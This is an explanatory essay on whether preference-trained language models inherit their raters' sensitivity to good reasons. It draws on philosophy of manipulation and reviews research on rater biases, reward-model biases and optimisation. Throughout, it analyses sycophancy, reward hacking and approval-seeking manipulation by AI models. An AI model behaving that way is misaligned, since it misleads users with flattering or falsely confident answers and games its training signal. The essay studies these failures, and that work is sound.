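# Whether language models trained on human approval inherit the raters' sensitivity to good reasons

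## The argument that raters' good judgement carries over to the model

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting the next word in large collections of writing. Before release, developers tune them further through preference training, in which people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give similar answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training bears on the philosophical question of what separates manipulation from honest persuasion. Some philosophers hold that influence is manipulative when its means are used for their effect, whether or not they show the audience good reasons. A reason is a consideration that supports believing or doing something, such as evidence that a claim is true. A model tuned to win approval may count as manipulative on this view. One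 reply is that people mostly approve of answers for good reasons, so a model selected on their approval inherits their sensitivity to reasons.

Suppose a healthy 65-year-old with no history of heart disease asks a model whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack, and the model produces two answers. One is a qualified no: at that age, for someone who has never had a heart attack or stroke, the risk of bleeding cancels out the benefit, though the advice is different for people with diagnosed heart disease. The other is a warm, firm yes: aspirin is cheap and simple, and doctors have recommended it for decades.

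The evidence supports the "no" answer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues guidance on preventive medicine, concluded in *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) that starting daily aspirin at 60 or older to prevent a first heart attack or stroke has no net benefit, and recommended against it. If the rater (a person whose judgement of answers goes into training) is a pharmacist who knows the guidance, they will pick the "no", but a rater without medical training may well pick the "yes". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Nearly half of adults mistakenly think benefits of daily aspirin outweigh risks* reports that 48% of US adults surveyed in November 2024 thought the benefits of daily aspirin outweigh the risks for most adults. Among respondents aged 60 and over with no history of heart attack or stroke, only 7% knew that the risks are greater.

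That belief is more outdated than foolish, since doctors gave healthy older people this advice for years. A third rater might choose the answer that says no for a bad reason, for example because it is longer and looks careful. Training records only which answer won, and not the raters' beliefs or reasons. How reliably a rater's approval follows good reasons depends on the rater's competence, meaning their knowledge, access to evidence, time and motives.

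### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* sorts most accounts into three groups, according to whether they define manipulation as bypassing the target's reasoning, tricking the target into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or applying pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing from the parent, and peer pressure doesn't have to trick anyone.

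In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation by something all manipulators leave out. On this "indifference view", influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the audience doesn't explain the choice of means. The first condition rules out accidental influence. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as a child in distress meets both conditions, because the fraudster wants the money and will use whatever brings it in. The fraudster doesn't value deception for its own sake, which is why Klenk thinks "indifference" describes manipulation better than "trickery".

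Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says that something reveals a reason if it makes people likelier to act, think or feel as their reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. Sound argument qualifies, but so can a picture or a display of emotion. Steering someone to the right conclusion without showing them the grounds for it does not qualify. The same paper contrasts the manipulator with the persuader, who wants to change someone's mind only insofar as the change rests on an understanding of the reasons for it. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) takes from Moti Gorin the case of a politician who argues well only because argument wins votes, and still counts her as a manipulator.

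### Why an aim can be a function

All these examples involve people with plans, and a language model has no obvious plans. If manipulation required an intention, one could dismiss the question at the start. Klenk does not, partly because intention is often missing even when people are behind the influence. For example, website owners can use software that tests several versions of a page on visitors and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That version may be a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user, even though the owner wanted only sales and never looked at how the page produced them. The effect on visitors was still not an accident, because the owner aimed at it.

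On this view, a goal can be a function, and animals, automated systems and simple artefacts all have goals in that sense. For example, a subscription page that makes cancelling tedious has the function of keeping subscribers, and this explains its design whatever any individual designer intended.

*Rethinking Manipulation* uses YouTube's "watch next" recommender as its worked example. The system optimises for keeping people watching and is not restricted to one way of doing so. Suppose it offers a viewer an extremist video because videos like this one hold attention. Whether the viewer has any reason to watch it plays no part in that explanation. The influence is therefore goal-directed and indifferent to reasons, so the system functions manipulatively even if no engineer meant it to.

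"Manipulative Machines", a paper in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), also does not require intention for manipulation. It counts a behaviour as manipulative if the behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of why the behaviour exists. The second condition rules out cases like that of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling a former drinking partner and suddenly craves a drink. The stranger's face bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger does not look that way because of the effect on Daniel. A recommender trained on viewing time, however, does show what it shows because of the effect on viewers. A behaviour therefore has a function when its effect helps to explain why it exists, and selection during training is a clear way for this to happen.

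Klenk wrote in early 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text, and treated tuning for influence as a possible future use. This seems inconsistent with the same paper's later description of preference training, in which developers tune a model towards the answers people choose. Getting a reader to choose an answer is an effect on that reader, so a chatbot trained this way seems to meet the first half of the definition. It is harder to say whether it meets the second half, which concerns what explains the means by which its answers get chosen.

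### How preference training works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version of this training that much later practice builds on. Their team at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model, called the base policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given question.

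The team then had the model write several answers to each question, usually four to nine, and asked a rater to rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the rater sees two answers and picks one. Both methods produce a large table showing which answer in each pair the rater preferred. The comparisons for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts.

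Human choices are too slow and expensive to guide every step of training, so developers fit a reward model to the table. This is a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how much raters would approve. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words, every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B, *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, gives the formula in two equivalent forms, here in plainer notation:

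P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so one can calculate it from the raters' choices. If 60 of 100 raters choose the confident yes on aspirin, the best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of the yes. If the raters are pharmacists and 95 of 100 choose the no, the gap is about 2.9 in favour of the no. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices in the table are as probable as possible under this formula.

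The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for choosing an answer. It gives the same reward difference, 0.41, whether the sixty raters who preferred an answer weighed the evidence or liked the tone. The reward model can only distinguish the two cases using patterns across many other comparisons.

The last stage is optimisation. The model receives fresh questions, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT and none with human labels, and produces answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues also charged the model for moving away from where it started. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary text prediction, the quantity to maximise, averaged over questions x and answers y, is

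r(x, y) − β · log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the size of the charge. A high β keeps the model close to its old habits. A low β, like a longer run of training, means more optimisation pressure: a stronger push towards whatever scores highest. Developers can also repeat the cycle, with raters comparing the new model's answers and a new reward model learning from those comparisons.

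Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies where success can be checked, as in mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. So if a current model responds well to evidence, preference training is only one of the stages where it could have learned to do so.

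### The inheritance argument

An answer is reason-tracking if different evidence would have produced a different answer. The inheritance argument, which replies to the charge of indifference, can then be stated more strictly, with five premises.

1. Raters approve mostly for good reasons. When they choose one answer over another, it is usually because the reasons favour it, and with different reasons they would have chosen differently.
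2. The reward model keeps this sensitivity. Its scores rise and fall with the considerations that moved the raters, including on answers no rater has seen.
3. Optimisation preserves it. Pushing the model towards high-scoring answers leaves the connection between score and reasons intact.
4. Raters stay independent of the model. Its answers do not change the beliefs, standards or attention with which raters judge it.
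5. Sensitivity acquired in this way counts against indifference. If answers track reasons because reason-tracking approval selected them, then revealing reasons is part of what explains them.

These premises imply that a model trained on approval has some sensitivity to reasons, or at least more than the video recommender has.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and if any one of them fails, the raters' sensitivity doesn't reach the finished model. Premise 5 is philosophical, and its appeal is easiest to see in the aspirin case with pharmacists as raters. Suppose the trained model advises healthy 65-year-olds against starting aspirin. It gives that advice because training made that answer more likely, training did so because the pharmacists chose it, and they chose it because the evidence supports it. The explanation for the advice therefore ends at the reason itself, whereas the explanation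 for the recommender's choices ends at the fact that people kept watching.

With lay raters, the same process leads the model to give advice that doctors have since withdrawn. So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, namely that a model inherits whatever sensitivity to good reasons its raters have, including any gaps.

Some early results are encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to take truthfulness into account. The resulting model, InstructGPT, made things up in 21% of cases on tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their own training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters outside it with 69.6%, so they had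 not merely memorised individual quirks.

The comparison is with untuned GPT-3, so part of the improvement may come from the imitation stage. Agreement between raters shows that they share grounds for choosing, but those grounds could include a weakness for confident prose. The instructions also mattered. When criteria conflicted, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Owain, in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, makes the broader claim that tuned models are more truthful than their own base models, but adds that developers had tuned them specifically for truthfulness. Both the instructions and this tuning fit a modest version of the argument, that approval passes on sensitivity to reasons when someone has deliberately made approval depend on them. They give less support to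 the idea that approval does so without that effort.

### The exploitation argument

The opposing argument is that training on approval rewards whatever raters approve of, whether or not it is well supported. This has the same effect as selecting for good reasons when raters most like the best-supported answer. But when they prefer a different answer, the same mechanism favours that one. Klenk makes a similar point about people, arguing that wherever they are rewarded for influencing others effectively, as in marketing or politics, they have a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to more effective and more dubious methods.

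Someone who presses this argument can grant premise 1, because "mostly" leaves room for exceptions and optimisation searches for answers that score well rather than sampling the raters' judgements in proportion to how often they are sound. The facts about aspirin limit how strong an honest case for taking it can be, but almost no limit applies to how assured an answer can sound. If assurance adds even slightly to the score, the optimiser can keep adding more of it. The main target is therefore premise 3, that optimisation preserves the link between score and reasons. The argument also threatens premise 2, because a reward model that has learned "sounds like an expert" instead of "is well supported" will predict most choices correctly and still mislead the optimiser. If answers can win approval by changing what raters believe or notice, premise 4 fails too.

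InstructGPT's training objective gives some support to the worry about optimisation. To limit over-optimisation of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They would not have needed it if they had expected higher-scoring answers always to be better.

The argument can also apply to premise 5. Suppose two training runs are identical except that pharmacists rate the answers in one and lay people in the other. The first produces a model that advises against aspirin, and the second a model that recommends it. A critic can say that the same selection rule produced both models and explains both in the same way, since each gives the answer that won its raters' approval. On this reading, the pharmacists' good reasons are a lucky feature of the audience, much as a well-informed electorate would be for Gorin's politician. A defender will answer that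 the audience is part of the explanation, and that a process with competent judges differs from one without them. Measuring how often the model is right can't settle this, because both sides expect the pharmacists' model to be right about aspirin.

The empirical premises of the two arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when optimisation pressure increases and the raters remain competent. If the inheritance argument is correct, answers should keep improving, or at worst level off, as scores rise. If the exploitation argument is correct, scores will eventually rise while support for the answers stalls or falls, a pattern known as reward hacking.

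### Two concessions from Klenk

Klenk grants that the indifference view may count too much as manipulation. If a system's outputs are there because they work, and nothing in the system aims to reveal reasons, then generative AI could turn out to be necessarily manipulative. Klenk finds that result unhelpful because it would blur a line between legitimate and illegitimate uses that plausibly exists. Defenders of the view therefore need a way to tell such systems apart. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The inheritance argument suggests looking instead at how the system's outputs were selected, which would separate a model whose raters approved for good reasons from a recommender trained on viewing time. Defenders of the indifference view thus have their own reason to hope that something like premise 5 is true.

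The second concession is that raters may miss faults. One proposed remedy for manipulative output is to have people label examples of it and train the model against them. Klenk replies that this depends on whether labellers can spot manipulation, that users have a questionable record of doing so, and that ordinary judgements about what counts as manipulation sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' accounts. Klenk is discussing manipulation, but the point applies equally to weak arguments and outdated medical claims. Raters can't mark an answer down for a fault they don't see, and the reward model has no other source for learning about it.

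## What raters respond to, and what the reward model keeps

A model can end up insensitive to reasons because its raters were, which would make premise 1 of the inheritance argument false. It can also end up that way because the reward model lost some of the raters' sensitivity when it turned their choices into scores, which would make premise 2 false. Better raters would fix the first problem but do little about the second.

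### Knowledge, evidence, time and motive

The four parts of rater competence can fail separately. The lay rater who approves of daily aspirin lacks knowledge, and ten more minutes with the same two answers wouldn't supply it. Knowledge here includes skill at reading people as well as facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, judged replies in conversations that called for empathy. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median verdict was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in it. No two experts split that way. One dissenting crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count towards the 48%, so a typical crowdworker disagreed with the experts less often than that.

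Other raters could usually spot a false claim when they had a correction to compare it with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a user voiced a misconception, for example that going out in the cold with wet hair gives you a cold. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the error and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the language model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The raters weren't the users who held these beliefs, so wanting to be agreed with can't explain their mistakes. The test was harder than ordinary rating, though, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

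Time matters because raters don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons except under the mouse pointer, to track what raters read. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The 300 participants earned $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons. They rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected, and they often made up their minds partway through. Stopping early is sensible when one answer is plainly off topic, and participants who read less didn't disagree with each other more. But skipping the end can mean missing a caveat like the aspirin answer's remark that the advice differs for people with diagnosed heart disease, because such caveats tend to come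 last.

Raters' motives differ because they want different things from an answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote on answers to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were paid to imagine that they had written the request. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. These preferences need not come from factual mistakes. A voter who wanted the request fulfilled has a motive for disliking a refusal, whether or not the refusal was right. Developers often mix such datasets, and the reward model then learns from people who wanted opposite things.

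### What predicts approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the features raters prefer in ordinary data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more in line with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature shifts the odds that an answer is chosen when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of the fitting, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

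No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features in every check. Truthfulness also helped, but Sharma and colleagues name an authoritative tone as the feature that sometimes had a larger effect than matching the user's views. The comparison probably slightly understates the effect of truthfulness, because GPT-4 judged it from the text alone and labeling errors usually make a feature's effect look smaller than it is.

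Agreeing with users isn't a fault when they are right, and a regression that treats all agreement the same can't show whether raters distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The study covered about 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

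| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which raters teach models to flatter. The two moral rows allow a sharper test. If raters track reasons, they should prefer agreement less when a claim is invalid than when it is contested. This holds in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but in Chatbot Arena the preference grows slightly. Similarly, as stakes rise, the preference for agreement falls from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but roughly doubles in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3. The datasets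 differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so we can't attribute all of this variation to the raters. Still, premise 1 seems to hold for some groups of raters on some topics and to fail for others.

Confident wording is a different problem because it affects whether raters notice errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while others gave the same texts an overall score. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

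Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Carelessness probably does not explain this, since crowdworkers passed more than 97% of the attention checks in the first part of the study. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not a neutral standard, but it is hard to see how their bias would have produced that reversal.

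Raters also care about presentation. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters chose as they did in 18,319 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Its explanations included clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Fifty people who reviewed a sample of the votes picked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time. However, both GPT-4o and these reviewers were guessing at other people's reasons, and they may have attributed a vote to clarity when the voter just liked the bullet points.

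Clarity is a good reason to prefer an answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is true. A rater can therefore choose for good reasons that don't depend on whether the claims are correct. For example, a rater might prefer an explanation of aspirin because it is clear, even though it is twenty years out of date. Premise 1 is easier to defend if "good reasons" covers everything that makes an answer useful, but it then gives less support to the inheritance argument, which needs sensitivity to the considerations that bear on what the audience ends up believing.

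Movva and colleagues found many preferences of this sort by training a network to sort the differences between answers into a small set of describable features. When length was held constant, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised it by 12 points, and in HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used a different method and found that educational content and clear, distinct sections counted most in favour of HH-RLHF answers. But Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might otherwise dominate the choices, so their results can't show how much raters care about correctness on such questions.

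Style may matter most when raters find two answers equally good in substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged two sets of notes on ableist language, one written by a human and the other by an AI system. They agreed with individual sentences from each set about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, a gap the study attributes to style and structure. If the substance really was equal, choosing the neater set did no harm. But a record of those choices would look the same if participants had found the AI's notes more accurate.

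### Evidence that raters respond to good reasons

InstructGPT is the best-known case of raters improving a model's truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that the tuned models were more truthful than GPT-3 even without instructions to be truthful, although the smallest version was slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the tuned models tended, more than GPT-3 did, to say nothing rather than confidently state a falsehood.

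The InstructGPT researchers instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is why the model hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. This is good evidence that the model learned the raters' standards, but weaker evidence that it learned the reasons for them, since a model that had learned when to hedge would have answered the pumpkin question confidently.

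More recent studies show that raters can recognize quality when they know the subject. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gave annotators legal answers of deliberately varied quality. Choosing between two answers recovered the intended differences better than scoring against expert-written criteria, and took a median of 1.92 minutes instead of 4.73. Such choices can therefore be a good way to use a competent rater's knowledge, even though they record only which answer the rater preferred.

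Crowds also often agree with experts. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a study of anti-immigrant hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the items where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% of those where it had split. Some of the splits probably reflect difficult material rather than a lack of skill. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models also disagreed about. Both studies involve labelling with fixed categories, which is easier to get right than choosing between two long answers. But they suggest that disagreement between raters is often a sign of a hard case, which a developer could send to someone better qualified.

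Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers also mostly preferred true answers, even over answers optimised to mislead them. On the whole, the evidence supports the "mostly" in premise 1 when raters can see what is at issue. How much that helps depends on whether the raters' mistakes share a pattern.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose eleven raters judge the same pair of answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least six of them are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 92%. With more raters the figure approaches 100%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. A majority can therefore be much more reliable than a single rater, provided that each rater is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent.

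The raters could also average 70% while their mistakes share a common cause. For example, on four questions in five, nothing misleads them, and each rater is right 80% of the time. On the fifth, the wrong answer sounds more assured, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. A majority vote of eleven raters is then right about 99% of the time on the ordinary questions but 8% of the time on the misleading ones, where one rater picked at random would do better. The vote's overall accuracy is 81%. With many more raters it settles at 80%, because large groups get the misleading questions wrong almost every time.

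Few developers pay for eleven opinions on each comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons. But training the reward model does some of the pooling, because it fits one scoring rule to thousands of choices by many people. Random mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, the gap is 0.85, much smaller than the pharmacists' 2.9, but the better answer still scores higher. If raters choose it only 30% of the time, the gap is −0.85, and collecting more data makes the reward model more consistently score the worse answer higher.

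Agreement between raters doesn't show whether their errors are independent or shared. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and their errors were independent, each rater would be right about 84% of the time, since two such raters agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Raters who all trusted the more confident answer would also agree often, but they would make the same mistakes. In de Langis and colleagues' study, agreement was only fair, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The reward model can average out disagreements if they are random, even though low agreement looks worse in a paper than high agreement.

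Raters probably share several of the weaknesses already described. The outdated advice on aspirin reached everyone through the same doctors and newspapers. Assertive wording hid errors from crowdworkers as a group, and most people who stop reading early will miss the same last paragraph. Shared errors matter most for the inheritance argument because they give the optimiser a stable pattern to follow.

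### What disappears when a choice becomes a score

However good a rater's reasons are, the training data record only which answer the rater preferred. The reward model must infer which of the many differences between the two answers led to that preference.

Suppose competent raters always choose the better-supported answer, and that in 90 of every 100 comparisons it is also the more assured one. A reward model that scores only assurance will then predict 90% of choices correctly, well above the roughly 72% that InstructGPT's reward models achieved. Only the other ten comparisons distinguish support from assurance. The raters made no mistakes in this example, so premise 1 is true and premise 2 could still be false. More comparisons of the same kind won't help much, but a few dozen pairs in which the assured answer is the unsupported one might.

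Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a realistic version of this. If the users in a dataset are mostly right, the data will reward agreement for a good reason, but may still teach the reward model that agreement itself earns approval. Length can mislead a reward model in the same way. *JudgmentBench* points out that quality in law often lies in edge cases and nuanced reasoning, which can make for longer answers. For a reward model trained on comparisons of legal answers, length would be a decent guide to quality, except when an answer was padded.

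*Style over Substance* (2026) measured how far such shortcuts can go, using people's preferences between descriptions of emotion. One predictor used only the length of each description and which model had written it. It scored 65.8 on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives about 50. Knowing which model wrote a description improved its predictions far more than knowing the length. Judges that the researchers had trained on the descriptions themselves scored 66.5 from the text and 66.8 with sound and video.

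That result could mean only that some models write better descriptions. A more telling test used pairs where people preferred the description from the model that usually lost. The trained judges still chose the usual winner in 63–80% of these pairs, so they matched the human choice well below the rate expected from guessing. This suggests they had learned which models usually win, and much less about why a particular description won. The study acknowledges that removing this shortcut might also remove real signs of quality that vary with style.

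### Surface biases in reward models

Researchers have measured the same kind of bias in general-purpose reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style biases, including biases towards length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. The exclamation marks come from openings like "Sure!", which give no evidence for the answer.

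*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent audit, tested five publicly available reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. The test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one almost three times as long. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. The oldest model did no better than chance when both answers were of normal length but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, so it was rewarding the padding.

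Several of the newer models had the opposite fault. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected, so these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model can therefore inherit biases from its raters and also acquire new ones from its developers' corrections. A bias towards short answers is no more sensitive to reasons than a bias towards long ones.

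The audit also tested the effect of confidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers without changing their content. When a correct answer was hedged this way, the reward models ranked it above wrong ones 22.6% less often on average. Preferring the unhedged version is reasonable when the answer is correct, but all five models also scored it higher when the answer was wrong. When the researchers labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence, the label each reward model favoured correlated only weakly with whether the model could identify the correct answer (0.35 at best, and close to zero for the oldest model).

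This bias probably comes from raters, at least in part. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF raters marked down uncertainty, and Hosking's crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers. A reward model that penalizes hedging may therefore have copied its raters accurately. Here premise 2 holds and premise 1 fails, because the raters' dislike of hedging didn't depend enough on whether the hedge was warranted. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to reward humility, and the model trained on their ratings tended to hedge.

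Fein and colleagues found a weaker bias towards the writing style of particular language models. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranked answers on average, but 4–16% for some pairings of reward model and writing style. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option also affected how often the reward models chose it.

Reward models are still of some use as judges despite these biases. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of whether they rank better answers first, the five models averaged 70.1%. The researchers could also reduce some of the biases with simple corrections. To remove the penalty for hedging, they found the direction in the network's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones and subtracted it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, which suggests that the penalty carried little information about quality.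 A separate correction, aimed at the confidence labels, raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model.

The same technique didn't work on agreement with users. All five reward models sometimes favoured answers that repeated a user's mistake, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were correct, or making some other trade-off. The models' internal signal for agreeing with the user seems to be mixed with useful signals, as we would expect if the raters had rewarded agreement mostly when the user was right.

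## What optimisation does where approval and good reasons diverge

Premise 3 of the inheritance argument is that training a model towards high-scoring answers preserves the connection between score and good reasons. This is easy to accept on most questions, because raters prefer the better-supported answer and the reward model scores it higher. It is doubtful where the raters prefer a worse answer or the reward model scores one higher. Optimisation could leave such a mistake about as common as it was in the raters' choices, make it rarer, or turn a slight preference for the wrong answer into a consistent one.

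Researchers have worked this out most fully for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsupported. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which preference training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. As the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, they find that whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparison data.

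### How pressure reweights answers

An ideal optimiser of the training objective, free to set every probability exactly, would end up at

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(k · r(x, y)) / Z

where β is the charge for moving away from the base policy, k = 1/β is the optimisation pressure, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the pressure itself, the inverse of its meaning here.) Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. At pressure 1, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. At pressure 5 the factor is 148.

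The paper's central theorem follows from this formula. Let g be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if the answer endorses a false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(k · r)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the base policy, and it is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger weights than answers without it. For a yes-or-no feature the right-hand side becomes

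p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of agreeing and correcting answers under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in the two groups. Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p₁ · p₀ is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that already reliably gives correct answers is partly protected from a biased reward.

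When optimisation is weak, the weights are nearly linear in the scores, and the direction of change depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

A similar theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which a developer has the model write N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer's weight is then N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. With 16 answers, the top-scoring answer has a weight of 16 and the median answer has a weight of about 0.0005. Both methods shift probability towards the highest-scoring answers, so as pressure grows, the result depends more on what those answers are like than on the average answer.

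### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward model can learn whether raters prefer agreeing or correcting answers only from comparisons between the two. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over all such pairs, and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals this statistic, so any bias toward agreeing answers in the reward comes entirely from the raters.

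Raters who usually prefer agreement can still produce a negative gap, because the statistic averages log-odds and doesn't count wins. Suppose nine in ten of a model's agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, which gives an average of −0.09. Weak optimisation pressure would therefore reduce agreement slightly, mainly by making fawning answers less common.

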